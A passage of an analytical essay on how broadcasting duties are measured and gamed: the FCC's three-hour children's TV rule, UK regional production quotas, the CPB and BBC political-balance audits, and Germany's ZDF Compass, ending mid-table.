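The 7 a.m. limit closed the early-morning loophole. Studies suggested that about 20% of educational programmes had aired before then. On weekdays, 1.3 million children were watching television at 6 a.m., compared with 5.1 million an hour later. The FCC also ruled out entertainment programmes with a short lesson attached to the beginning or end.

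The main remaining loophole was the first condition. The FCC would ordinarily rely on the "good faith judgment" of broadcasters to decide whether education was a significant purpose, and would step in only as a last resort. It also declined to require stations to use independent educational advisers. It wanted to avoid judging programme content, and it expected parents and community groups to challenge weak claims using the on-air labels and the stations' quarterly reports.

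The educational label was a self-certified value label, since the stations that awarded it also benefited from it. The FCC could easily check a programme's length and time slot, but it left stations to judge whether children would learn anything. The Los Angeles Times' *A Little Light From the TV Set*, an editorial on the compromise, noted that the White House expected even the sitcoms *The Cosby Show* and *Saved by the Bell* to qualify.

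### Outside evaluations of the label

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center tested the labels independently. For *The Three-Hour Rule* (Schmitt, 1999), trained coders evaluated three episodes of most of the programmes that commercial stations in Philadelphia listed as educational. They considered whether the lesson was clear, well integrated into the story, involving and relevant to children's lives. Two coders scored 15% of the sample separately and agreed on average 87% of the time.

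All ten stations showed at least three hours a week, and six showed more. The coders rated 33.3% of the programmes highly educational, 45.5% moderately educational and 21.2% minimally educational, meaning they had little or no educational value. About a quarter of 91 programmes from other parts of the country fell into the lowest group. The true share may be higher, because distributors supplied many of the episodes, and syndicated programmes that the researchers recorded off air scored worse than those sent to them.

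The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2000) put 23% of programmes in the lowest group in its next evaluation and reported that the share had been between a fifth and a quarter every year. Weak programmes were often about sport or had vague lessons, and they were more likely to be for teenagers. The rule let stations choose any age group up to 16. In 1995 the FCC had recognised that this might favour older children, who have more money to spend and whose programmes can also attract adults. The law's limits on advertising also applied only to programmes for children aged 12 and under. Schmitt lists six weekly slots of core programming on the NBC station in Philadelphia, all aimed at 13- to 16-year-olds, including the basketball programme *NBA Inside Stuff*.

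In January 2001 the FCC reported that commercial stations were complying with the guideline (*Staff Reports on Children's Educational Television*). This was compatible with Annenberg's results, because a station could show three hours of programmes that met every formal condition and still teach children very little.

Children Now, an advocacy group, published another evaluation in 2008. Next TV's *1 in 8 Kids Shows Meet Educational Bar* reports that researchers scored 120 episodes on six criteria, including how clearly a programme presented its lesson and how important the lesson was to a child's development. They rated only one in eight programmes highly educational. On Wisconsin's *What Is Educational Television?* adds that a little more than 60% were moderately educational, which leaves about a quarter in the lowest group. The top group was much smaller than in 1999, but the two studies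 used different criteria and samples, so this does not establish a decline. Kunkel, one of the researchers, had long criticised broadcasters, but Annenberg's separate team had found a lowest group of about the same size in 1999.

### The Univision settlement

The FCC eventually acted on a claim about content. In 2005 the United Church of Christ opposed the renewal of the licence of a Cleveland station owned by Univision, a Spanish-language broadcaster. The FCC's *Shareholders of Univision Communications Inc* (2007) records that this station and others had listed *Complices al Rescate*, a soap opera about 11-year-old twins, as the core programme that fulfilled their duty to children. The church argued that the programme was for a general audience. An expert it hired called the educational content "at best" incidental, according to Education Week's *Federal File* (2007). In 2006 a coalition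 of Latino organisations made similar objections to two other soap operas on Univision's San Francisco station.

In 2007 Univision agreed to pay $24 million and to follow FCC conditions for two years. Next TV's *Univision Agrees To Pay $24M To Settle Kids TV Complaint* reports that the complaints covered 24 stations over 116 weeks. Much as the FCC had planned in 1996, outsiders read the stations' reports, checked them against the programmes and complained. But the FCC also had unusual leverage, because Univision's owners were selling the company for about $13.7 billion and the licences could not change hands while the complaints were pending. The payment was less than 0.2% of the sale price.

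The settlement made it riskier to present a general-audience soap opera as an educational children's programme. It did less to encourage stations to improve children's programmes with weak or vague lessons, which were the more common problem in the Annenberg studies. Rules with numerical limits are easier to enforce. TV Technology's *Univision Pays $300,000 to Settle FCC Investigation into Kidvid Violations* reports that Univision later paid that sum over advertising and website addresses in children's programmes. The FCC could settle that case without deciding what a programme taught.

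### The 2019 loosening

The FCC's *Children's Television Programming Rules; Modernization of Media Regulation Initiative* (2019) relaxed the conditions. Core programmes may now start at 6 a.m. A station can meet the guideline with 156 hours a year, still an average of three hours a week, but up to 52 of those hours need not be weekly programmes. Under one route to compliance, those 52 hours can include short items such as public service announcements.

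The main reason for the change was that children were watching much less broadcast television. Between 2000 and 2017, their average daily viewing fell from 115 minutes to 37, while their viewing of online video rose from 2 minutes to 123. Data from NBC and CBS suggested that 95% of the audience for the educational programmes on their stations was over 18. On average, fewer than 90 children per station watched any one of these programmes through an antenna. The FCC nevertheless kept the guideline, because some children, particularly in poor and minority households, still relied on free broadcast television.

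The case for the earlier start was weaker. The FCC cited data that 11.5 million children used a television between 6 and 7 a.m. in an average week. That figure counts every child who did so at least once, while the 1996 figure of 1.3 million counts those watching at 6 a.m. on a weekday, so the two are not evidence that the audience at that hour had grown. The changes therefore reopened part of the early-morning loophole without adding an independent check on educational value. Stations still have to report on their children's programming, and Broadcast Law Blog lists these reports among its dates for January 2026.

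### How a programme counts as made outside London

The British quotas concern where broadcasters make programmes, so they may seem easier to check. They date from the Communications Act 2003 and apply to the BBC, ITV, Channel 4 and 5. Ofcom's *Regional TV production and programming* (2021) says that production outside London spreads investment and jobs, and gives viewers a wider range of programmes and perspectives. The boundary is the M25, the motorway that circles London. News does not count, because Ofcom accepts that network news operations cannot practically be based outside London.

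According to Ofcom's *Updated Guidance*, a programme must meet two of three criteria:

- **Base:** the production company has a substantive business and production base outside the M25. In Ofcom's *Regional production and regional programme definitions*, an earlier version of the rules, this means the usual workplace of the executives who run the regional business, the senior staff on the production and those who seek new commissions.
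- **Spending:** at least 70% of the production budget goes on work outside the M25. Ofcom's *Proposed new Guidance and explanatory* leaves some costs out of the calculation, including performers' pay, archive material, sports rights, prize money and the production fee.
- **Staff:** at least 50% of the off-screen talent is based outside the M25. Freelancers count if they live there, according to Pact, which represents producers.

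Each criterion has a different aim. The spending test is meant to bring investment to an area, and the staff test to create jobs at different levels of seniority. Since a programme needs to meet only two criteria, it can qualify without achieving one of these aims.

The BBC and Ofcom also attribute programmes to particular nations. Rhodri Talfan Davies, the BBC's director of nations, acknowledged in 2025 that a few programmes could count as Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish "solely on account of the location" of their production office, even though most of the budget might go to other parts of the UK (Kahn, 2025, *BBC sets regional production criteria following 'Traitors' row*).

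Suppose a ten-hour quiz series costs £7 million. Performers' pay, prizes and the production fee take £2 million, which leaves £5 million to count. The company manages the series from an office in Glasgow but films it in northern England. It spends £3.1 million there, £0.5 million in Scotland and £1.4 million in London. Of the off-screen staff, 60% are based in London, 30% in northern England and 10% in Scotland.

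| Criterion | Threshold | Quiz series | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base outside the M25 | Substantive base | Managed from Glasgow | Pass |
| Spending outside the M25 | 70% | 72% | Pass |
| Off-screen staff outside the M25 | 50% | 40% | Fail |

The series counts as made outside London. Because only its office ties it to a single nation, all ten hours can count as Scottish, although Scotland receives 10% of the countable spending and about 7% of the full budget. If Ofcom credited hours in proportion to countable spending, the series would earn one Scottish hour. That would remove most of the benefit of the arrangement, but Ofcom would need reliable accounts of where every production spent its money.

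### Tighter rules and new disputes

All the main broadcasters met their regional quotas in 2017, with 933 qualifying titles, according to the Royal Television Society. But producers had complained that broadcasters did not apply the rules consistently. Ofcom's consultation *Review of Regional TV Production and Programming Guidance* proposed collecting more evidence from broadcasters and introducing spot checks.

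In its final decision, *Review of regional TV production and programming guidance*, Ofcom made clear that companies relying on the base criterion must manage the production from that base. Ofcom also stopped broadcasters from counting self-promotional material and excluded the production fee from the 70% calculation. The stricter guidance applied to programmes broadcast from 2021. Ofcom's yearly register of qualifying programmes lists the criteria each one met, so an outsider can see which qualified without passing the staff test.

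These changes made it harder to qualify with an office that did no real work. Ofcom kept the two-out-of-three rule, but did not add detailed checks on which jobs made up the 50% of staff. Directors UK (2019), which represents directors, objected that without such checks it could not tell who was being employed. A production could hire junior staff locally and bring directors from London. The actors' union Equity pointed out in a motion to the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, that on-screen performers did not count towards the staff test.

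Screen Scotland, Scotland's public agency for film and television, published research by the consultants Oliver & Ohlbaum (2024) on the BBC's record, covering programmes that counted as Scottish between 2014 and 2022. Screen Scotland reports that companies with headquarters in London made 80% of the episodes that the 15 largest producers of such programmes supplied to the BBC, compared with 43% for Channel 4. The agency's director, David Smith, said in Prolific North that the BBC had met much of its Scottish quota with projects "bought, sold and owned in London".

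Ownership is only indirect evidence of gaming, since a London company can run a large Glasgow branch that employs local staff. But profits and decisions about future programmes may still stay in London. The BBC could therefore meet its quota for years without helping many independent Scottish companies grow.

The dispute reached a wider public in January 2025, when a LinkedIn post criticised the BBC for counting *The Traitors* as Scottish. Most staff at its producer, Studio Lambert, were based in London. Tim Davie, then director-general, conceded that the numbers for some productions were "not perfect". Ofcom defended its criteria, saying that they encouraged innovation and flexibility, according to Broadcast's *All Ofcom articles*.

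In May 2025 the BBC adopted a stricter standard, pledging not to commission a new network production regionally unless it was confident that the producer would spend at least 70% of the budget locally "and/or" draw significantly on local programme-makers and crew. It also said it would try to spend its target of 17% of its network television budget in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland without relying on programmes that qualify only through their offices. This addresses the weakness in the quiz example, but Kahn notes that the BBC had not explained how it would measure "significantly". Because of the "or", a producer who misses the 70% threshold can still qualify under this vaguer condition. Commissioning can take three years, so the results may not be clear until 2028.

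The Media Act 2024 led to further changes. Under Ofcom's *Proposals to update the PSB quotas*, the quotas became fixed hours and spending amounts instead of percentages, so a broadcaster's obligation no longer falls automatically when it makes fewer programmes. Programmes on broadcasters' online services can also count. The law firm Wiggin (2025) reports that the regional spending quota will also rise by 2% a year. Updated guidance took effect in January 2026.

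The arguments continued in 2026, when Peter Strachan told the Scottish Parliament in written evidence that regional production was "a system that fails Scotland's freelancers". In October, Screen Scotland published research based on the views of broadcasters, producers, freelancers and academics. Considine (2026), in *Screen Scotland reports concerns on regional quotas*, reports that most supported keeping the quotas but confidence in the rules and their enforcement was fragile. Critics complained of "brass-plating" (opening an office that does little), "lift-and-shift" (moving an existing production to a new area) and bringing in senior staff from elsewhere. The research is evidence that people in the industry distrust the system, but it can't establish how many programmes use these methods.

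A dispute over BBC local radio shows that self-reporting can cause trouble even when the measure is just a number of hours. The BBC must broadcast a minimum amount of original local programming each year. In March 2026 David Lloyd, a radio executive and former regulator, complained that several stations were falling short. The rules required the BBC to consider the complaint first, and the BBC dismissed it. Stanley (2026) reports in *A question of quotas* that Ofcom took up the matter in its next annual report on the BBC, and argues that the case raises serious concerns about how the BBC records its own output.

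### Is a crude quota better than none?

Supporters could defend the three-hour rule without claiming that it was precise. The *Los Angeles Times* editorial argued in 1996 that three hours a week "beats nothing", which was what too many stations offered. If a Philadelphia station showed exactly three hours and its programmes matched the city's average, about 2.4 of those hours would be at least moderately educational.

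It is less clear how much of this the quota added. In 1992, before the quota, the stations in Kunkel and Canepa's study already claimed more than three hours. Those claims were unreliable, so there is no sound baseline. The best evidence of a benefit comes from scheduling. Schmitt found that the rule had increased the number of educational programmes shown when children were likely to watch, whereas many had previously aired before dawn. FAIR also reports that an NBC executive admitted the network would probably have shown something else on Saturday mornings without the requirement.

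Figures from before the quota suggest that a vaguer duty can also have some effect. Squire Rushnell, a former head of children's television at ABC, estimated that the three main networks together provided 11.25 hours of educational children's programmes a week in 1980 and 1.75 hours in 1990. The FCC had dropped its public-interest guidelines between those years. By the 1994–95 season, after the act but before the three-hour rule, the networks planned 5.75 hours. The NAB disputed parts of this count, and other changes in the market may have contributed to the rise.

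The three-hour rule also had drawbacks. Once networks supplied three hours of qualifying programmes, local stations had less reason to make their own. By the time of Schmitt's study, 27% of the locally made programmes that stations had reported in December 1997 or 1998 were no longer on the air as core programming. Broadcasters can also treat a minimum as a target. In the 2008 Children Now study, 59% of broadcasters showed only the required three hours.

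In Britain, Oliver & Ohlbaum found that Scotland's television production sector had grown steadily, and by 2025 the BBC was spending more than 60% of its network television budget outside London. The quotas probably helped, but streaming companies such as Netflix and Amazon also make programmes in Scotland. Screen Scotland, one of the system's main critics, still wants to keep the quotas. It told the Scottish Parliament that the BBC and Channel 4 were the "bedrock" of the industry and that the industry's health depended partly on Ofcom's quotas.

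The defence is therefore strongest as an argument against abolishing quotas, and it gives regulators little reason to keep weak definitions. A programme that qualifies only through a regional office takes up quota hours that could have gone to one with a local crew. Screen Scotland wants Ofcom to judge broadcasters on outcomes such as lasting companies, skills and jobs. These outcomes are closer to the rules' purpose, but they take years to appear and have many causes. Ofcom could not easily tell whether a camera operator in Glasgow had a job because of the BBC, Netflix or both. If it replaced the quotas with such outcomes, it would lose an obligation that it can check every year.

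## Audits of political balance and the independence of editors

An auditor of political balance has to judge the content of programmes, which Ofcom does not need to do when it counts hours and budgets. Someone must choose which programmes to check, decide what counts as balance and judge which way a statement leans. Those choices can influence what editors are willing to broadcast, which puts such audits in tension with editorial independence, the freedom to decide on content without direction from government, owners or funders.

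Two disputes show how a check on content can become, or appear to be, a way to control it. In the United States in 2004, the chairman of the body that funded public broadcasting had programme guests secretly classified by their politics. In the United Kingdom in 2025, a leaked memo about internal reviews of BBC journalism led to the director-general's resignation. The BBC also commissions thematic reviews, a different kind of audit that avoids some of the problems in both cases.

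### The secret monitoring of *NOW with Bill Moyers*

Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) in 1967 to pass federal money to public television and radio while protecting them from political pressure. The president appointed its nine board members, and no more than five could belong to the same party. CPB could not produce or schedule programmes. The law required it to give broadcasters as much freedom from interference as possible, but also to ensure objectivity and balance in programmes on controversial subjects. From 1992 it had to review national programmes for balance regularly, and it could pay for new ones to correct an imbalance.

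CPB had never settled how to do this. According to the CPB Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Actions Violating The Public Broadcasting Act of 1967* (November 2005), the corporation had planned a content analysis in 1986 but abandoned it after an outcry. CPB staff concluded that most people wanted balance but did not agree on what it meant.

Kenneth Tomlinson, a former editor-in-chief of *Reader's Digest*, became chairman in 2003. He wanted to show PBS, the public television network, that its current affairs programme *NOW with Bill Moyers* was not balanced. In early 2004 he hired a consultant, Fred Mann, without telling the rest of the board, most of whom learned about the contract from the newspapers. Mann had spent more than 20 years at the National Journalism Center, where he helped students find jobs. His contract, eventually worth $20,200, did not name the programmes he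 would monitor.

Mann listed each episode's topics and classified its guests as conservative, liberal or neutral (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2005). Depending on the topic, he also recorded whether guests supported or opposed President Bush's administration and whether they agreed with the host. Tomlinson later added three other programmes.

| Programme | Episodes | Topics | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|
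| *NOW with Bill Moyers* | 38 | 95 | 164 |
| *The Tavis Smiley Show* | 23 | 42 | 43 |
| *The Diane Rehm Show* | 15 | 28 | 54 |
| *Tucker Carlson: Unfiltered* | 2 | 5 | 8 |

### Why the labels were unreliable

Some of the labels were odd. Current's *Public gets glimpse of bias monitoring* reports that Mann labelled Senator Chuck Hagel, a Republican, a liberal, apparently because he had criticised the war in Iraq. Hagel had praised Ronald Reagan in the same segment. Mann labelled Bob Barr, a conservative former congressman, "anti-administration", and the conservative commentator Bill Kristol neutral. He also labelled several reporters liberals, including Deborah Amos of National Public Radio (NPR).

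Mann mistook Hagel's opinion of one policy for his political philosophy. Suppose a programme invites five conservatives and five liberals to discuss the war, and three of the conservatives oppose it. A coder who made the same mistake would count eight liberals and two conservatives. Coding a larger sample this way would repeat the error. A recommender that used these labels to balance a list would repeat it too, and might add a supporter of the war to offset a Republican senator.

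Unlike the Annenberg researchers who evaluated children's programmes, Mann had no written criteria and no second coder to check his labels. His sample was also a poor basis for comparing programmes because it included 38 episodes of *NOW* but only two of Tucker Carlson's programme, which had just started. The contract also called for checks on accuracy and misleading statements, but Mann followed Tomlinson's spoken instructions and looked only at guests' views.

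### What the Inspector General found

Kenneth Konz, CPB's inspector general, investigated at the request of senior members of two House committees. He concluded that reviewing programmes for balance was lawful and that the 1992 law required it. But he criticised Tomlinson for doing so without the board's authorisation, agreed criteria or notice to broadcasters.

The legal violations concerned Tomlinson's actions outside the monitoring. While CPB and PBS were negotiating over a new conservative-leaning programme, *The Journal Editorial Report*, he dealt directly with one of its creators and suggested a format. The law barred board members from such programming decisions. Konz also found evidence that Tomlinson had applied "political tests" in recruiting CPB's chief executive, which the law prohibited. In emails, Tomlinson told staff to threaten to withhold money from PBS unless it balanced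 its schedule, but Konz found no evidence that anyone had made the threat.

CPB paid the full $4.1 million cost of the new programme's first season, about 200 times what it paid Mann. PBS had been planning to add another programme since 2002, and Tomlinson had no role in choosing Carlson's, so the monitoring does not explain every change to the schedule. But he pressed for *The Journal Editorial Report* while holding evidence against *NOW* that the makers of *NOW* could not examine or dispute. Once PBS added the two programmes, he decided he no longer needed Mann's results. Mann never wrote a final report, and Tomlinson told investigators that publishing the results would have damaged public broadcasting.

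Today's *Former CPB chair violated law* reports that Tomlinson resigned from the board in November 2005, after Konz had privately shared his findings with its members. Tomlinson had argued that news reporting was open to scrutiny, and that he had also had to face critics of his published work as a journalist. But unlike Tomlinson, an ordinary critic cannot use public money to finance a rival programme.

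CPB's legal protections did not oblige Congress to keep funding it. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion that it had already approved for the corporation, and in January 2026 CPB's board voted to dissolve it.

### The Prescott memo

The BBC dispute began in a committee of its board, the Editorial Guidelines and Standards Committee. After a review by Nicholas Serota in 2021, the BBC gave the committee two outside advisers. One was Michael Prescott, a former political editor of *The Sunday Times*, who served for three years and left in mid-2025. He then wrote a 19-page memo to the board, arguing that executives had repeatedly failed to deal with serious problems. Unhappy with the response, he sent it to Ofcom and the government's culture department. The *Telegraph* first reported on the leaked memo on 3 November 2025, according to IBC. On 9 November the director-general, Tim Davie,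 and the head of BBC News, Deborah Turness, resigned.

Prescott drew mainly on reports that David Grossman, an experienced BBC journalist, wrote for the committee. The reports covered the 2024 US election, race, sex and gender, the war in Gaza and the BBC's Arabic service. The forum thread *Culture War Roundup for the week of November 10, 2025* (2025) reproduces part of the memo.

The best-known case was *Trump: A Second Chance?*, an edition of the BBC documentary series *Panorama* broadcast a week before the election. Grossman counted one supporter of Donald Trump among the main contributors and ten people who questioned his fitness for office. He also found that the programme had joined two parts of Trump's speech of 6 January 2021 that were 54 minutes apart, so that Trump appeared to tell supporters he would walk with them to the Capitol and "fight like hell". The programme then showed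 the Proud Boys, a group of his supporters, marching towards Congress, although they had set off before he started speaking.

In another case, BBC Verify, the corporation's fact-checking unit, reported in February 2024 that drivers in areas with many ethnic minority residents paid more for insurance, even where accident and crime figures were similar. Grossman found that all the data were at least five years old and left out other factors insurers consider, such as an area's claims history.

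An internal review also looked at the 219 news alerts the BBC sent to its app users in September 2023. Only four concerned illegal migrants or asylum seekers, and three of those were about poor conditions or mistreatment. The BBC sent 12 alerts about the comedian Russell Brand that month.

Anyone with a transcript can check the edited speech, but judging the alerts requires knowing what share of the month's important stories were about asylum. If the share was 2%, a proportionate selection would have included four or five asylum alerts, but if it was 6%, it would have included 13. The memo lists asylum stories that two news wires carried and the alerts left out, but it does not give the number of omitted stories on other subjects. The count of asylum alerts is therefore a good reason to investigate further, but weak evidence of bias.

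### How the cases were selected

Prescott and Caroline Daniel, the other outside adviser, gave evidence to MPs on 24 November 2025. The transcript, the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), shows that cases went through several rounds of selection. The standards committee chose topics for Grossman, who wrote what Daniel called "quick takes" to start a discussion. Prescott then chose which findings to put in his memo. He told MPs that the whole committee had agreed the topics and that he thought he had suggested only one, but in the memo he describes raising both the *Panorama* programme and the insurance story.

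In a 20-page report on the US election, Grossman called the coverage "generally excellent". Prescott left this out of his memo. He told MPs that the memo was "edited highlights, intended to get action", and conceded that people could fairly call the American section unbalanced. He had written the memo for board members, who could read Grossman's full reports.

Selecting only errors that favour one side can make a balanced broadcaster look biased. Suppose a broadcaster publishes 20,000 items a year and 200 contain a serious error, half favouring the left and half the right. A critic can accurately list 30 errors that all favour the left. Each of them should be corrected, but the list cannot show which way the broadcaster leans.

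Prescott did not claim that it could. He told MPs that the BBC was not institutionally biased, and that his complaint was about managers who treated failures as isolated mistakes instead of looking for common causes. The errors are more relevant to that complaint, because they show how managers responded. But a fair test of it would also include problems that managers handled well.

Asked by the MPs about politics, Prescott described himself as a "centrist dad" and agreed that Sir Robbie Gibb, a member of both the board and the standards committee, was a friend. Gibb had spent 25 years in BBC news before becoming communications director to Theresa May, a Conservative prime minister. Rupa Huq, a Labour MP, suggested that the chosen subjects were all culture-war issues with the same political slant. Prescott answered that nobody knew in advance what Grossman would find. His answer defends the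 findings but only partly addresses Huq's point, because a committee that examines the subjects one side complains about is more likely to find the errors that side cares about.

### What the BBC accepted and disputed

Samir Shah, the BBC's chair, told MPs in a letter on 10 November 2025 that executives had fully accepted Grossman's conclusions on several stories, including car insurance and the reporting of casualties in Gaza (BBC News, *BBC chair's letter to the Culture, Media and Sport Committee in full*). The standards committee had also accepted that the BBC mishandled an Iowa opinion poll that suggested Kamala Harris would beat Trump. The BBC had restructured its Arabic team and appointed new editors to oversee standards.

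Shah rejected the idea that the BBC had buried the problems, since the memo relied on research the BBC itself had commissioned. He called the memo a "partial description" of the evidence. The committee had found, for example, that the BBC's overall reporting of polls was very good and that much of its coverage of sex and gender was impartial and accurate.

The BBC changed its position on the *Panorama* edit. Executives had defended it in May 2025, when Jonathan Munro, a senior news executive, said that shortening speeches in this way was normal practice. In November, Shah apologised because the edit had given "the impression of a direct call for violent action". Caroline Thomson, a board member, told MPs that news executives had still wanted to apologise only for not making the cut visible. They thought the overall impression was right because Trump had used the word "fight" 15 times in the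 speech. Thomson, Shah and Gibb believed the edit had misled viewers about what Trump said.

Prescott said the BBC took six months to act decisively on the insurance story, while Shah said it took the story down within six days. Both figures fit Gibb's account, in which a long time passed between Prescott's first email and a proper discussion, but the BBC acted six days after the committee had the full facts. Anyone auditing how quickly a broadcaster corrects errors therefore has to specify when they start counting.

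Before the leak, BBC News had received no complaints about the programme, which Shah gave as one reason the committee had not pursued the matter further. More than 500 arrived afterwards. Viewers were unlikely to notice the edit because it left no visible join. Prescott had not noticed it either, and he thought Grossman noticed it only because Grossman had covered the election. A system that relies on complaints would probably have missed the edit.

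### What followed by late 2026

The BBC replaced the standards committee. *BBC overhauls editorial committee after Trump speech row* reports that the new one excludes the BBC's chair and head of news but that Gibb kept his seat. Thomson, whose review led to the changes, became the new committee's chair. Minutes from the BBC Editorial Standards Committee (2026) list four members at its March meeting, all non-executive directors. This separates the committee from the managers whose output it examines, but its members still sit on the board that runs the BBC.

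Trump sued the BBC for $10 billion in December 2025. On 10 November 2026, a federal judge in Florida allowed the defamation claim to proceed, without ruling on its merits, and dismissed a separate claim about unfair business practices. *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) also reports that another judge had ordered Trump to give evidence under oath by 11 December.

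Ofcom, the UK media regulator, is also gaining the power to enforce rules on the BBC's online material, including rules on impartiality. Previously, it could give only a non-binding opinion on whether that material met the BBC's guidelines (Ofcom, 2026). It consulted on a new code until 27 August 2026.

In October 2026, as the government prepared its proposals for the next charter, MPs called for an end to political appointments to the BBC board. The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026) argues that the BBC must be independent of government and be seen to be. Board appointments matter for audits because board members decide which parts of the BBC's journalism to review.

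### Thematic reviews

The Serota review also led the BBC to introduce thematic reviews of impartiality. Each covers a whole subject, and the BBC commissions them without waiting for a problem with a particular programme. It publishes their terms and names the reviewers. The economist Andrew Dilnot worked on a review of taxation and public spending. Madeleine Sumption, a migration researcher at Oxford, led another on migration, and a third covered portrayal and representation. Daniel told MPs that the reviews took many months and usually drew on hundreds of interviews.

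Reviewing all the coverage of a subject, such as migration, makes it harder to choose only embarrassing examples. Reviewers can find good reporting as well as bad, and can notice questions that journalists rarely ask. Outsiders can compare the report with its terms of reference and criticise the named reviewers for their methods. But the BBC still chooses the subjects and the reviewers, so it could avoid a subject it expects to be uncomfortable.

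Changing routine practice through the reviews has also been difficult. The taxation review recommended that presenters challenge guests who call for more spending to explain what they would give up in return. Prescott asked whether editors would check this after each programme. He recalled being told not to worry because everyone at the BBC had read the report, but none of the staff he asked had read it. Shah replied that Dilnot had spent a long time explaining the findings in the newsroom, and Sumption advised the BBC for a further year after her review.

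To find out whether interviews changed after the report, the BBC could randomly sample interviews from before and after it in which guests asked for more spending, and count how often the presenter raised the trade-off. If the share rose from 20% to 60%, the recommendation probably had some effect. Editors would also need to monitor how presenters asked, since a question asked only as a formality could raise the share without telling the audience anything. Prescott's conversations with acquaintances and a reviewer's visits to the newsroom cannot establish whether interviews changed.

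| | CPB monitoring | Grossman's reports and the Prescott memo | Thematic reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions | The chairman alone | The standards committee commissioned the reports; Prescott wrote the memo on his own initiative | The BBC |
| Who samples | The chairman chose programmes; Mann labelled guests | The committee chose topics, Grossman gathered evidence and Prescott selected from it | Named reviewers, within published terms |
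| Who sees the result | The chairman, until the press obtained it | The committee and executives, until the leak | The public |
| What sanction follows | No formal penalty, but the chairman backed a rival programme | Corrections, guidance and some discipline; after the leak, resignations and a lawsuit | Recommendations, which the BBC may fail to carry out |

The document with the least systematic sample had the most severe consequences. Thematic reviews have a sounder basis but little force of their own. Stronger sanctions would encourage editors to act on these reviews, but would also give anyone who wanted to influence the BBC more reason to seek control over which subjects are reviewed and who reviews them.

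### What payers are owed and what reporters risk

People who pay for a public broadcaster have a good claim to know whether it meets its duties. Because the licence fee covers all live television, British households cannot stop paying the BBC as easily as they can cancel a newspaper. Individual viewers also see only a fraction of its output. The UK Government's *The BBC Mid Term Review* argued that the corporation could restore its reputation for impartiality only by being more accountable and open about its work on the subject. The *Panorama* case supports this view. The BBC had the relevant facts in January 2025 but did not apologise until November, after they had become public.

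The opposing concern is that scrutiny makes journalists avoid justified criticism of powerful people. After the monitoring of *NOW*, a producer could reasonably expect a Republican critic of the war to be counted as a liberal, and the safest response would be to invite someone else. Daniel said that the BBC had come to judge its programme editors partly on impartiality, and acknowledged that internal reviews could frustrate programme makers. Thomson argued that managers who seem defensive are often protecting staff who take risks under pressure.

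Such an effect is hard to measure because it consists largely of programmes that nobody makes. The two disputes give reasons to expect it but little direct evidence of its size. Researchers could compare the guests and subjects of monitored programmes before and after journalists learned of the monitoring, using similar unmonitored programmes to account for changes in the news.

Balance can also conflict with accuracy. Prescott thought the BBC should have followed its critical programme about Trump with an equally critical one about Harris. Munro replied that impartiality did not require companion programmes, and Huq objected that the two candidates' records were not equivalent. Auditors who demand equal numbers of critical programmes will penalise editors whenever the facts are less favourable to one side, but they cannot find bias if they accept any difference that editors call justified.

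Sampling cannot settle that disagreement, but a well-designed audit can prevent one person from deciding it alone. Editors and critics can debate the criteria before anyone looks at the programmes, and reviewers can then draw episodes at random and code each one twice. The people who control funding should not choose which programmes to audit. Tomlinson made that choice while also seeking money for a rival programme. The same separation matters for severe sanctions, as in the Netherlands, where a dispute over the broadcaster Ongehoord Nederland raised the question of whether it could stay in the public system.

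## The ZDF Compass: a legal duty to measure quality

German law requires public broadcasters to set quality standards for their programmes and a regular procedure for checking them. ZDF, a national television broadcaster with an operating budget of about €2.6 billion in 2025, responded with the ZDF Compass. The Compass is a set of indicators ranging from how much people watch to whether they think ZDF is worth its share of the household broadcasting fee. It covers much more of ZDF's remit than viewing figures do, but it relies mainly on asking the audience.

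### What the treaty requires

The 16 German states jointly regulate broadcasting through the Interstate Media Treaty. It applies to ZDF, the national radio broadcaster Deutschlandradio, and ARD, an association of nine regional broadcasters. Their remit is to help people form opinions freely and so meet society's democratic, social and cultural needs. They must provide culture, education, information and advice. Entertainment also counts toward this remit if it suits a public service broadcaster.

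Germany's states tightened the rules on quality from July 2023. ZDF had to report every two years on how it was fulfilling its remit, on the quality and quantity of its output, and on its plans. Its supervisory body, the Television Council, had to adopt quality standards and a standard procedure for checking whether they were met. ZDF's *Bericht gemäß § 31 Abs. 2 Medienstaatsvertrag* (2023), a report to the state parliaments, explains how the broadcaster complied.

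Under the council's standards, ZDF must separate news from commentary, state whether an opinion poll is representative and treat opposing views as equally as possible. If a programme presents only one view, ZDF must balance it elsewhere in its output. An auditor could check compliance by examining programmes, but the Compass, which ZDF introduced to check quality, relies heavily on surveys.

The states then agreed a larger reform, *Siebter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2025), which took effect on 1 December 2025. It keeps the quality standards and the checking procedure but, as ARD told the state parliaments, drops the broadcasters' own two-year report. Instead, broadcasters must regularly analyse their performance using comparable metrics. A new Media Council of six outside experts reports every two years on whether the broadcasters as a whole fulfil their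 remit.

### The three-step test

Some online services also need approval before they start. When a broadcaster plans a new service, or a major change to an existing one, it must tell its supervisory body:

- how far the service meets society's democratic, social and cultural needs
- how much its quality adds to competition among news and other media
- how much it will cost.

The supervisory body must give outsiders at least six weeks to comment and must obtain an independent report on market effects. Approval requires two-thirds of the members present and more than half of all members. The broadcaster must publish the result and the expert reports.

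ZDF's Television Council opened this procedure on 13 March 2026 for changes to the online services of ZDF and two joint channels, 3sat and phoenix. In May, the digital policy association D64, Wikimedia Deutschland and others responded with *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme zivilgesellschaftlicher Organisationen im Rahmen des Drei-Stufen-Tests* (2026). They supported ZDF's plans to expand its archives and keep programmes online for longer. But they objected that ZDF described an increase in freely licensed material only for its schools service, and asked it not to make anything exclusively for commercial platforms.

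These are arguments about what society needs, and the test has no scale for scoring them. Like the BBC's public value test, it requires evidence and reasons but leaves the decision to judgement. Since the reform, broadcasters must also use their performance analyses and the Media Council's reports to argue that a service meets a need.

The test doesn't cover existing programmes unless a service changes substantially. In *A Compass to Navigate the Audience* (2025), a case study of the ZDF Compass, Riemann notes that broadcasters often fill this gap with commercially driven audience data. The Compass is meant to provide a broader, continuing assessment.

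### The four levels of the Compass

ZDF arranges its indicators in four levels. It assumes that people have to use a programme before it can affect them, and that use and perceived quality lead to impact.

| Level | Examples of indicators | Data sources |
|---|---|---|
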